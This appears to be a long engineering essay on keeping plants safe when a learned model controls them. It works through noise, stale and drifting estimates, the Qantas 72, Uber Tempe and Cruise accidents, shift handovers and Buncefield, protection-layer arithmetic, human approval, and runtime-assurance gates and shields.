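Noise typically makes two successive estimates differ by about 2.8 points. From that jump, the derivative term calculates a rate of 170 points a minute, more than 300 times the fastest real rise. If the PLC computes the rate at every 10-millisecond scan, the whole jump falls within one scan and the calculated rate is a hundred times higher still. Many engineers leave the derivative term out of noisy loops for this reason.

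The proportional term turns noise into valve movement. If the valve moves by 2% of its travel for each point of gap, a typical error moves it by 4%. The tank's valve takes 2.4 seconds to move that far, and a new order arrives every second, so the valve is almost always moving. Its order can change up to 86,400 times a day, which wears the seals and bearings without improving control of the level.

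Averaging the last 60 estimates would cut the standard deviation to about a quarter of a point if the errors are independent. The average describes the tank as it was half a minute earlier, which hardly matters when the tank fills this slowly. In a faster process, the delay can make each correction arrive too late and overshoot, so that the quantity swings back and forth around the setpoint, which engineers call hunting. Averaging also does not remove a constant error.

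### Missed updates

When a model crashes or misses its deadline, its last number stays in the PLC's memory. The watchdog timer does not trigger, because the PLC's own scan is still running normally. A common check is a counter that the model increases with each estimate. If the counter stops, the PLC can detect that the value is old. The counter keeps rising when the model runs on frozen inputs, so the PLC also needs the time at which the inputs were measured.

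Once the PLC has detected the gap, its program must hold the last value, use a fixed substitute or trip. Holding is reasonable while the real quantity cannot have moved far. The tank's level rises by at most half a point a minute, so if engineers can accept one point of unseen change, the program can hold the value for two minutes. According to the ATSB, Airbus judged that the A330 could fly on a held value of one critical measurement for no more than 1.2 seconds during rapid manoeuvres.

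The program also needs a rule for going back to live data. A number that arrives just after a fault should be checked more carefully than usual, since the fault may still be there.

### Drift that stays in range

A model can also go wrong slowly. An error that grows by a tenth of a point a day makes the estimate 15 points too low after 150 days, but it never trips a check for sudden jumps, and each estimate stays within the valid range.

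The level loop hides this drift by correcting for it. It holds the level shown in the control room at 84%, so the true level climbs to 99%. A one-point disturbance then makes the tank overflow. An alarm or trip that uses the same estimate will not detect the rise, just as Buncefield's high-level alarm did not when it relied on a faulty gauge.

Only a comparison with something else reveals the error. If a second, accurate instrument raised a fault when the two readings differed by five points, the true level could reach only 89% before the fault alerted someone. On the A330, a drifting sensor likewise can have only a minor effect before its value differs too much from the middle of the three and the computers reject it. But if two sensors err by a similar amount at the same time, the computers reject the correct one. Airbus had identified that case and, according to the ATSB, considered it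 extremely improbable.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. The accident shows how a controller with fixed rules can respond to a wrong number, whatever produced it. It is evidence only about the controller's side of the interface, because no learned model was involved.

The wrong value was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls and loses lift if this angle gets too high, so the flight computers lower the nose to reduce it. Three sensor units supplied the angle. Two minutes before the accident, one began to send brief spikes of false data marked as valid. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, but it could not establish what triggered the fault.

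For most quantities, the computers used the middle of the three values, which one bad unit cannot move far. Angle of attack was an exception because two of its sensors sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong, and the middle value would then be wrong even though the left sensor was correct. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limited how quickly that average could change. If either sensor strayed too far from the middle value, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next sample without comparing the sensors again or limiting its rate of change.

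Airbus's simulations reproduced the first dive with this sequence:

1. A first spike from sensor 1 starts the hold, with the angle at its true value of 2.3°.
2. The spike ends in less than a second, so the computers do not exclude the unit.
3. A second spike, of 50.6°, is present when the 1.2 seconds run out. The computers average it with the 2.3° from sensor 2 and get about 26°.
4. The second spike ends about 0.4 seconds later. The limit on the rate of change is active again by then, and it slows the return from 26° to the true value.

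The false angle triggered two protective functions. One commanded 4° of nose-down movement from the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, and the other commanded 6°. For nearly two seconds the captain's pull on the stick had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds, and almost everyone without a fastened seat belt hit the ceiling. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

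A larger error would have done less harm, because above 30° the computers would have switched to a simpler control mode in which one of the two protections does not operate. An ordinary debounce would also have helped. The function that ordered the 4° acted immediately at cruising height, but below 500 feet it required a high angle to last for two seconds. Since the computers excluded a unit after one second of disagreement, spikes from a single unit could not trigger the function below 500 feet.

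Latches limited the number of dives. After each dive, internal checks reduced the computers' authority over the elevators, and after the second the system settled into the simpler mode. The ATSB therefore considered a longer series of equally severe dives unlikely.

Airbus had added the 1.2-second hold in 1991 and 1992 to fix a different fault, found on a test flight. The new filter correctly handled sudden steps, steady drifts and single spikes, but it could fail when switching from held data back to live data. ATSB thought engineers could probably have found this weakness by systematically testing all types of input in every mode, especially during transitions between modes. Experience in service gave little warning, because this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. Airbus then redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it (ATSB,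 2011).

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the car's software interpreted her in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision.

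| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
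| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The wrong value was the woman's category. The sensors tracked her until the crash, and her successive positions would have shown her walking steadily towards the car's lane. But whenever her classification changed, a fixed rule excluded the earlier positions, which were correct, from the prediction of her path. The software then based the prediction on an assumption about the new category, such as that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane or that an unknown object would stay where it was.

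The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because it did not assign that goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed speed, and only while it continuously detected them as a pedestrian.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally placed her in the car's path and detected an emergency. A second rule then made the system wait one second in any emergency that needed hard braking, unless the operator took over sooner. During the wait, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

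The purpose is the same as that of debounce on the tank, but a one-second delay has very different consequences. In that time the tank's level rises by less than a hundredth of a point, while the car, at 43 miles an hour, travels 19 metres.

After the wait, the system would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

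Removing the delay would not by itself have prevented the collision. The software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the limit, but only 1.2 seconds were left. The car itself could brake harder; police calculated an average deceleration of about 9 metres per second squared for that road. Because of the erased positions, more than four seconds in which gentler braking could have worked had already passed when the emergency began.

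The car's human operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene. She was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the true benefit could have been smaller.

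After the crash, Uber kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, removed the one-second delay, and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. It also let the braking build up four times as quickly. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, down from 45, so this does not show whether the delay was needed at the higher speed.

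### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran into her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

The evidence is weaker than for the other two accidents. The main public account of the technical causes is an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) released in redacted form with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise commissioned this work, so it isn't an official investigation. Koopman's (2024) paper on the crash relies mostly on the same documents.

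Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the first impact. It would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, when the woman had only just landed in its lane, but it began to brake 0.25 seconds before. A human driver would probably have hit her too.

The taxi struck the woman while she lay in its lane, but because its software had an inaccurate record of her position, it classified the impact as a side collision. Given this wrong value, a fixed rule made the taxi move toward the outermost lane to stop there, when the correct response was an emergency stop on the spot.

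The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even the wrong rule should have kept it still. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the software's map. The software therefore rejected the taxi's position as a stopping place, and the taxi drove forward, reaching 7.7 miles an hour.

The changing labels made no difference to the response here, unlike in Tempe, where they were central. The software classified the woman only intermittently, but its post-collision rules treated everything other than a vehicle like a pedestrian, so, according to Exponent, the lapses did not contribute to the second movement. The errors that mattered were in locating her and the edge of the lane. A person under the car was also hard to detect by the usual means. The software briefly detected her legs, which were visible to a side camera, but did not classify or track them after the impact.

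Pulling over is a sensible rule after a minor collision, because stopping in traffic can cause another collision. But doing so safely requires knowing that nobody is under or beside the car. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

A check meant for a different purpose finally stopped the taxi. The woman's body resisted the movement, so the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the other three. At 5.8 seconds after the impact, the accumulated difference triggered a fault state that ordered an immediate stop, and the taxi came to rest three seconds later. Because the check compared wheel rotation, it worked even though the software had lost track of the woman and misidentified the edge of the lane.

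## What a shift handover catches and what continuous control removes

The Cruise taxi stopped because a check on its wheels did not rely on the software's mistaken record of the street. Plants that people run in shifts get a similar check two or three times a day, when someone who has been away takes over. That person has to work out the state of the plant afresh and may notice that something does not fit. A model that controls a plant continuously has no such changeover.

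### How a handover works

HSE divides a handover into three elements: the outgoing staff prepare, the two sides exchange what the next shift needs to know, and the incoming staff cross-check it as they take responsibility. HSE advises staff to do the handover face to face, in speech and in writing, and to take as long as it needs. That can be up to 30 minutes on a 12-hour shift, according to *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013).

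The cross-check is the part of a handover most likely to expose a wrong measurement. An operator who hears that the tank is at 84% can look at a separate gauge before accepting the number. Operators at Canadian nuclear plants "walk the board" when they arrive, which means they review the displays and alarms on the control panels themselves.

*Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) compared handovers at those plants with others at a railway dispatch centre, an ambulance dispatch centre and NASA's space shuttle control centre. The NASA observations came from *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson and Woods, 2001), a study of 16 handovers during one shuttle mission. The controllers asked 75 questions, eight of which were attempts to detect errors, such as "Do you know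 that for sure?" The rest opened a topic, asked for detail or confirmed that the listener had understood.

That is about one error-seeking question for every two handovers. Controllers evidently used handovers to look for mistakes, but the number of questions doesn't show how many they found. Patterson and colleagues looked for 21 handover practices and saw 19 of them in use, but did not test whether any made the work safer.

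Some of the practices gave the incoming person a chance to object. At NASA, the outgoing controller stayed for an hour after the briefing and could correct misunderstandings. In all four settings, the outgoing person kept responsibility until the briefing ended. One shuttle controller kept it for several hours because nobody had yet diagnosed a fault in a power unit.

### Why a newcomer may see the error

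People who have watched a problem develop can become fixated and keep their first diagnosis after the evidence counts against it. Cook and Woods, in *Operating at the Sharp End*, a study of how anaesthetists and other practitioners make mistakes, argue that a wrong first diagnosis is often reasonable because the early signs point to it. The person goes wrong by missing later signs, discounting them or reinterpreting them to fit the diagnosis.

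Cook and Woods trace this to ordinary ways of thinking that usually work well. People may fail to shift their attention, fail to recall something they know, not think of another explanation, or prefer a single cause when two faults are present. An operator who has believed all night that the tank's inlet is shut could easily take a rising level reading for a faulty sensor.

The operator starting a shift sees the old and new evidence together and has no earlier conclusion to defend. Patterson and colleagues cite research in which a fresh perspective helped people detect fixation errors.

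*Behind Human Error* reproduces an account of an incoming flight director questioning his controllers during the Apollo 13 emergency. Seventy-nine minutes after the explosion, they wanted to shut the valve feeding a second fuel cell, which would have permanently ruled out two-thirds of the command ship's power supply. Lunney, the flight director, was ten minutes into his shift. He repeatedly asked whether they were sure, and agreed only after a controller had polled his team once more. These questions were the last chance to catch a mistake. They turned up none, and the explosion had in fact already closed the valve.

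### What handovers lose

A shift change brings a fresh view, but it also loses knowledge. Incoming staff may not hear about an event, or may misunderstand or forget it. Patterson and colleagues list consequences that include a wrong picture of the system, dropped tasks and unjustified changes of plan. According to Human Factors 101, several studies report more accidents around shift changes, with the highest rate at the start of a shift. That pattern doesn't prove that the handovers caused the accidents, but it suggests that handover can add risk as well as reduce it.

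A shift handover failed on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988. Workers had removed a relief valve for service and loosely fitted a blank in its place, but nobody had recorded this in the control-room or maintenance logs. According to Honeywell's *Effective Shift Handover*, the two shifts discussed the work on the pump but not the missing valve. When the crew restarted the pump, it leaked a flammable cloud, and the explosion and fire killed 165 people on the platform. The inquiry treated the handover as one of many causes.

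Twelve-hour shifts need half as many handovers as six-hour ones, and the same two people often relieve each other. They learn the plant's recent history well, but a misunderstanding can also pass back and forth between them unchallenged, as Wilkinson and Lardner point out and as happened at Buncefield.

### Buncefield

The overflow at the fuel depot happened because a gauge and a switch failed, as the first section described. Given the timing, a handover could have done little about it that night. The official account is *Buncefield* (2011), by the COMAH Competent Authority, which consists of the two British agencies that jointly regulate major hazards. The shift times below come from Wilkinson and Bell's *The contribution of fatigue and shift-work to the Buncefield explosion* (2015).

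| Time, 10–11 December 2005 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50 | Petrol starts to flow into Tank 912 |
| 19:00 | Night shift due to take over |
| 03:05 | Gauge display stops rising while the tank keeps filling |
| 05:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the roof |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, and the vapour explodes almost at once |
| 07:00 | Next handover due |

The gauge froze eight hours into a twelve-hour shift. The overflow happened 83 minutes before the next handover, so nobody took over between the fault and the overflow.

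The tank had three level alarms, but all of them used the frozen reading. An independent switch above them should have closed the incoming pipelines. It needed a padlock on its test lever, but the installers seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, so each periodic test could leave the switch unable to work. More than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour spread about 360 metres across before people outside the control room noticed it and raised the alarm. Over 40 people were injured, none fatally, and the fire lasted five days. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, five companies were later convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

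Earlier handovers had a better chance of catching the fault. The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 102 days since the tank returned to service, and about 200 handovers took place in that period. Supervisors often freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. They logged the fault only some of the time, so the operations manager did not know how often it happened. Each shift dealt with a single stuck gauge, and nobody connected the 14 incidents.

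The handovers were also poor. They usually lasted about ten minutes, and the supervisors received no pay for the overlap. The handover form covered only one of the three pipelines, and not the one that filled Tank 912. It recorded conditions at the end of the shift but not what had happened during it. Wilkinson and Lardner found that nobody had to review the gauge system's status at changeover, so HSE's third element, the cross-check, was missing.

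As a result, the supervisors confused which pipeline was filling which tank. According to Wilkinson and Bell, the same two supervisors had been involved since 9 December, and their mistake survived several handovers. Under the arrangement they had in mind, neither petrol tank would have filled that night, so they weren't expecting an alarm and didn't worry when none sounded. They were also probably tired. The rota needed ten people but had only eight, and it included runs of seven 12-hour shifts.

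Even an alert supervisor would have struggled. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. Anyone relying on the old rate would have expected to have an hour left when only 37 minutes remained. The control screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had connected it. Unless the independent switch stopped the flow automatically, supervisors could stop that pipeline only by telephoning another terminal or using a call point on the neighbouring site.

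Buncefield is therefore weak evidence that handover, as practised there, catches errors. But a good handover could have caught the recurring fault and the false belief about the pipelines, both of which lasted for days.

### What continuous control takes away

Automatic controllers have always kept running through shift changes, but when people interpreted the readings and chose the setpoints, they handed their conclusions over to the next shift. When a model does that work, operators may still relieve each other twice a day, but the incoming operator can take over without examining the model's conclusions.

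Continuous control removes the second person's review that a shift handover provides. Each new estimate from a Kalman filter inherits part of the previous one's error. A particle filter can do worse. If resampling eliminates all its particles near 95%, later measurements can't restore them unless the random disturbance is large enough to move some particles back there. This resembles fixation, and passing the estimate back to the same filter every second resembles two supervisors relieving each other. Restarting the filter without its history removes the inherited error, but the restarted filter still uses the same sensors and assumptions.

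Continuous control also removes written doubts. A model that records one estimate a second leaves 43,200 in a 12-hour shift, but none of them is a note such as "gauge stuck again, watch it". At a handover, people also pass on opinions about what should happen next. One shuttle controller told his successor that a leaking power unit should be off during re-entry, so that the successor could argue for this if others reopened the question.

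An incoming operator can also refuse to take over until someone has explained a fault, and the outgoing operator is expected to give that explanation. When a model is in control, it stays in control by default, and anyone with doubts has to justify interrupting it. *Behind Human Error* raises the question of how much evidence a person needs before overruling a machine's diagnosis.

Finally, a handover sets aside time for a briefing. In all the settings that Patterson and colleagues studied, staff put off most other actions until the briefing was over. A controller that acts on every new estimate has no such pause.

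### How much time the tank allows

The tank takes 32 minutes to fill from 84% to the rim, and the inlet valve takes one minute to close. Someone therefore has to order the valve shut within 31 minutes, or within 19 if the level is already at the trip limit.

Shift handovers are far too rare to reliably catch a fast failure such as an overfill. With 12-hour shifts, the chance that a handover begins during a randomly timed 32-minute overfill is 32/720, or about 4%. Handovers can catch errors that last for days, provided that the incoming operator compares the model's estimate with another source. The drifting model in the previous section took 150 days to become dangerous, enough time for 300 handovers.

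An operator needs an alarm to stop a fast overfill. Suppose it sounds at 87%, which leaves 25 minutes to order the valve shut. The operator might take five minutes to notice the alarm and find the right display, ten to work out whether the reading is real, and five to close the inlet. These illustrative times add up to 20 minutes, leaving five to spare. If the alarm first sounds at 90%, the same operator is a minute too late.

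Neither alarm leaves enough time under the nuclear industry's thirty-minute allowance. An alarm at 84% would just meet it, but 84% is the tank's normal level, so the alarm would sound all day. Even the alarm at 87% needs a better signal than the model's raw estimates, which have a standard deviation of 2 points and would cross 87% about 240 times an hour while the tank stood safely at 84%.

Diagnosis is usually the hardest step to shorten. At Buncefield, 24 minutes passed between the overflow and the fire alarm, even though the escaping petrol formed a visible white cloud.

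### The credit for an operator's response

Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate how often an accident will happen despite all of a plant's defences. They take the frequency of the event that could start the accident and multiply it by each independent layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD). They commonly count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer with a PFD of 0.1, which matches the Health and Safety Executive's figure for a well-designed system.

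Suppose the tank's normal control fails in a way that would overfill it once in ten years, and its trip has a PFD of 0.01. The expected number of overflows a year is

- with the operator: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000 years
- without the operator: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000 years.

Removing the operator makes overflows ten times as frequent. A trip with a probability of failure on demand of 0.001 would restore the original frequency, but it would have to meet a safety integrity level one step higher, which often requires duplicate sensors and valves.

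Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities gives the wrong answer if the level loop, the operator's screen, the alarm and the trip all use the model's estimate. If that estimate is then too low for long enough to cause an overflow once in ten years, the true rate is 0.1 per year, a thousand times the calculated 0.0001. An operator who sees only the model's estimate should therefore not be counted as protection against the model's errors.

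The starting frequency can also be wrong. Buncefield's gauge stuck at a rate of about 50 times a year. If one in fifty of those episodes had coincided with a tank filling that nobody else was tracking, the hazard would have begun once a year, ten times as often as in the example.

### Engineered substitutes

One possible substitute is to give the model permission that expires. The PLC accepts the model's setpoints for a fixed period, then switches to an automatic fallback unless someone renews the permission. The model therefore stops if nobody responds, whereas at Buncefield the absence of alarms looked like normal operation. The right period is hard to choose. Renewal every 12 hours recreates the handover and is much too slow to prevent an overfill. Renewal every ten minutes would be fast enough, but it would require 72 confirmations a shift, and few people would examine the plant properly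 each time. A machine could renew the permission instead, but the protection would then depend on what the machine checks.

The most useful check for the PLC is to compare the model's estimate with an independent instrument. Suppose the estimate sticks at 84% while the tank fills, and the PLC compares it with a separate level gauge every five minutes. After ten minutes, the two differ by five points. If a fault triggers when the difference exceeds five points, it will appear by the fifteenth minute at the latest, when the level is at most 91.5%. That leaves at least 16 minutes to order the valve shut. The comparison does not show which reading is wrong, so the safe response is to close the inlet and investigate.

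At Buncefield, comparing the gauge with the inflow would have exposed the frozen reading more than two hours before the overflow. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the gauging system already had a function that compared a tank's intended movement with its actual movement and could raise an alarm. Apparently nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912. The COMAH Competent Authority says later versions of the system had an alarm for mismatches between level and filling data, so the two accounts may describe different functions. In either case, the supervisors also lacked flow readings for the pipeline concerned. An automatic comparison requires a second measurement, and someone has to keep the comparison working.

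A machine-written log could replace part of the written record. It would have counted the 14 stuck readings without relying on each supervisor to report them. A useful log would record when the model's interval widened, when its inputs left the tested range and when operators overrode it. Patterson and colleagues judged that the automated logs of 2004 could supplement a conversation but not replace it, because the logs could not pick out significant changes, unexpected events or urgent priorities. A language model can now summarise a log, but a summary that draws only on the faulty estimate will repeat its error. Somebody also has to read the log, and a plant without handovers has no set time for that.

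Drills in manual operation keep people able to take over, and they also test the equipment those people would need. Any drill that used Buncefield's emergency stop button would have revealed that the button did nothing. But drills and tests change the plant while they are under way, and the tests of Buncefield's independent switch left its lever unsecured. The procedure has to end with a check that everything is back in its working state.

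Of these measures, only the independent comparison is fast enough to protect the tank by itself. The others mostly support the slower work of handover, such as finding recurrent faults and keeping people competent.

### The case for human approval and its limits

A plant could instead require a person to approve each of the model's actions, and official advice on AI in industry often favours keeping a person in the loop. Approval restores a second reader who can refuse an action. That person may also have information the model lacks, such as that a contractor is working on the tank.

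*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for nuclear control rooms. Software agents recommend steps from the emergency procedures, while a simulation of the operator's thinking predicts workload and likely confusion. Another component estimates the probability of human error. If the combined risk exceeds a threshold, the system restricts its autonomous actions and requires the operator's approval. Xiao and colleagues tried it on a reactor simulator and report that it constrained unsafe recommendations while leaving the decision to people.

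A high predicted chance of human error helps trigger the request for approval, so the request may reach operators when they are least able to judge it. A simulator trial can't show how carefully operators would check the recommendations after a year in which nearly all of them were right.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny and to overlook problems it doesn't flag. Suppose an operator approves 72 actions a shift and one in a thousand is wrong. The operator will see a wrong one about every 14 shifts. Checking each action for two minutes would take 144 minutes of every shift, nearly all of it spent confirming correct actions, so the checks would very likely get shorter. The one-in-ten failure rate for alarm response does not apply here, because an alarm warns the operator that something is wrong and a plausible setpoint does not.

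At both Buncefield and Tempe, people relied on automation that had given them no warning. The depot's supervisors depended on alarms that could not sound, and Uber's operator was looking towards her phone. Neither case shows how common such reliance is, and fatigue, poor training and weak supervision also contributed.

Operators' judgement gets worse over time as they lose skill. Those who only approve actions get little practice in controlling the level, so they have less experience to compare a strange recommendation against. But more manual work is not always safer, because automation can reduce errors overall. Xiao and colleagues cite studies of the move to digital control rooms in which the reported percentage of human-error incidents fell from 49% to 41%, although new errors appeared, such as operators losing track of which mode the system was in.

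Responding to alarms takes up the same attention. The tank's single-reading rule produces about 58 false crossings in a 12-hour shift, and investigating each for five minutes would take an operator almost five hours. Buncefield's eight supervisors each used the level alarms in their own way and sometimes let a tank rise past the highest one when storage was short. When operators routinely let the level pass an alarm, they can no longer rely on that alarm to tell them the level is dangerous.

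Requiring an operator's approval can also leave the operator with the blame but no real control. *Operating at the Sharp End* calls this a responsibility-authority double bind and warns that machines that diagnose and plan can create it. An operator who has ten seconds to decide and must explain every refusal to a production manager is in this position. Cook and Woods review the limited research on the problem, which suggests that separating responsibility from authority makes organisations worse at handling surprises.

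Approval therefore works best for decisions that can wait and are rare enough for a person to study. On the tank, these include making a large change of setpoint, reopening the inlet after a trip and letting a new version of the model take control. Closing the inlet should not require approval, because a needless closure loses some production but a late one lets the tank overflow.

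## Gates between the model and the actuator

An operator cannot approve every valve movement, so an automatic gate between the model and the actuator checks each proposed action and admits, changes or rejects it. When the gate rejects an action, a fallback takes over, which is a controller or safe state that engineers have justified separately. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call this arrangement runtime assurance in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The gate only has to account for how the plant behaves, so verifying it gets no harder as the model grows more complex, and engineers don't have to verify it again each time they retrain the model.

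Suppose for now that a gate on the example tank knows the true level exactly, while a model proposes what the inlet should do.

### Range and rate limits

The simplest gate keeps a number within a fixed range. If a model supplies the setpoint for the level loop, the PLC can apply one line of arithmetic:

admitted setpoint = max(80, min(86, proposed setpoint)).

Clamping keeps a setpoint within fixed limits. If the upper limit is 86 and a language model writes 94 instead of 84, the level loop receives 86. A rate limit also restricts how fast the setpoint can change. At 0.1 points a minute, a wrong 94 that lasts for one minute moves the setpoint only from 84 to 84.1. A lasting error takes 20 minutes to move it to 86, and someone may notice the error in that time.

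Both limits take a few lines of code, and engineers can test them exhaustively. But a rate limit should usually apply in only one direction, because slowing the inlet's closure could cause an overflow, while slowing its opening does no harm. On Qantas Flight 72, a rate limit prolonged the effect of the false angle.

Fixed limits also do not depend on the state of the plant. A command to open the inlet fully is within the valve's range whether the tank is 84% or 99.9% full. To rule out an overflow at every level, a fixed range would have to keep the inlet closed.

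### The Simplex architecture

A gate that takes the plant's state into account can be much less restrictive. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others introduced in the late 1990s so that engineers could safely upgrade a control system while it was running. It pairs an untrusted controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple, trusted one. In each cycle:

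1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the plant would reach if the action went ahead.
3. The monitor checks whether the trusted controller could keep the plant safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, a switch passes the proposed action to the actuator. Otherwise the switch passes the trusted controller's action.

The third step is the difficult one, because a plant can be within all its limits now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. A car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall hasn't hit it yet, but no brakes can stop the car in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the limits now from the smaller set of states in which the plant can go on satisfying them. A gate has to keep the plant in the smaller set.

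On the tank, the fallback is to close the inlet. This takes one minute, during which the level rises by up to 0.5 points. If the model asks to fill for another minute, the gate should permit it only if

level + 0.5 × (1 + 1) ≤ 100.

The first 1 is the minute of filling, and the second 1 is the minute of closing. The table compares this rule with two weaker rules.

| Rule | Highest level at which it permits another minute | Highest level once the inlet has closed |
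|---|---|---|
| level ≤ 100 | 100 | 101 |
| level + 0.5 ≤ 100 | 99.5 | 100.5 |
| level + 0.5 × (1 + 1) ≤ 100 | 99 | 100 |

The middle rule checks only that the tank won't overflow during the minute of filling. By the end of that minute, a later overflow may be unavoidable.

The gate doesn't replace the trip at 90%. Engineers who want to keep the model from setting off the trip can lower the gate's limit from 100% to 90%, and the gate will then block another minute of filling once the level is above 89%.

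The rule also shows why a gate should decide often. A gate that decided once a second could permit filling up to about 99.5%. The limit would drop to 94.5% with a decision every ten minutes and to 69.5% with one every hour. With hourly decisions, the gate would never let the model fill a tank at its normal level.

For a tank, one line of arithmetic is enough to check whether the fallback could still recover the plant from the predicted state. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches for more complicated plants. Engineers can compute the recoverable states in advance, which makes the check fast, but the computation may be impossible for a system with many variables, and the methods often leave out states that are recoverable. Alternatively, the gate can simulate the fallback in every cycle, starting from the predicted state, and check whether the plant reaches a small region that engineers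 already know to be safe. This is easier to build, but the further ahead the simulation runs, the more sensitive it becomes to noise and errors in the plant model.

Another advantage of simulation is that the fallback's planner doesn't have to be trustworthy. If the planner fails to find a safe plan in one cycle, the gate can follow the last plan that passed its check. Even a neural network can propose fallback plans, provided that a verified check accepts each one before the plant depends on it.

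### When stopping is dangerous

Closing the inlet is a good fallback because nothing bad happens to a storage tank that stops filling. If the tank instead supplied cooling water to a reactor and drained at half a percentage point a minute, a tank at 84% would run dry 168 minutes after the inlet closed. The fallback would then need a further stage, such as shutting down the reactor before the tank emptied.

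Some machines cannot stop. An aeroplane needs airspeed to stay up, so its fallback may be to fly in a circle clear of obstacles. A spacecraft can move to an orbit that stays clear of other craft. In both cases the fallback is a movement that the machine can safely repeat, and the gate has to check that the machine can still reach it.

The right way to stop can also depend on facts that the controller has wrong, as when Cruise's taxi tried to pull over instead of stopping on the spot.

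Two fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If each limit has its own gate and the system deals with the ground first, the aircraft may cross the airspace boundary. A plant could face the same problem if a full tank required the inlet valve to close, but running against a closed valve would damage the upstream pump. A single gate that accounts for both limits can sometimes find an action that satisfies both, but it takes more work to build and verify. With separate gates, engineers have to decide beforehand which limit matters more.

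### Shields computed from a formal model

An engineer can work out the example tank's recoverable states by hand. A shield is a gate for which software computes these states from written safety rules and a simplified model of the plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for controllers that learn by trial and error, which may otherwise try dangerous actions as they learn.

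Alshiekh and colleagues also use the example of a storage tank, which holds 100 litres of hot water. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. They write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always or at the next step.

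The software treats the problem as a game between two players. One controls the flows and may choose any values that the simplified model allows. The other controls the valve and loses if it ever breaks a rule. The game has 602 positions, and the software finds all those from which the valve player can avoid ever losing, whatever the flows do. The shield then forbids any action that could lead out of those positions.

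In the resulting shield, the valve may not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, it must stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could enter and none leave. A tank at 93 litres could then reach 99, and the rules require it to stay below 100. The three-second minimum has the same effect as the one-minute closing time on the example tank. The shield also opens the valve when the tank is nearly empty. Neither valve position is always safe, so the fallback has to depend on the level.

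A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or correct its choice afterwards. Correction also works on a model that has finished training and has no information about the shield. A model trained behind a correcting shield may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

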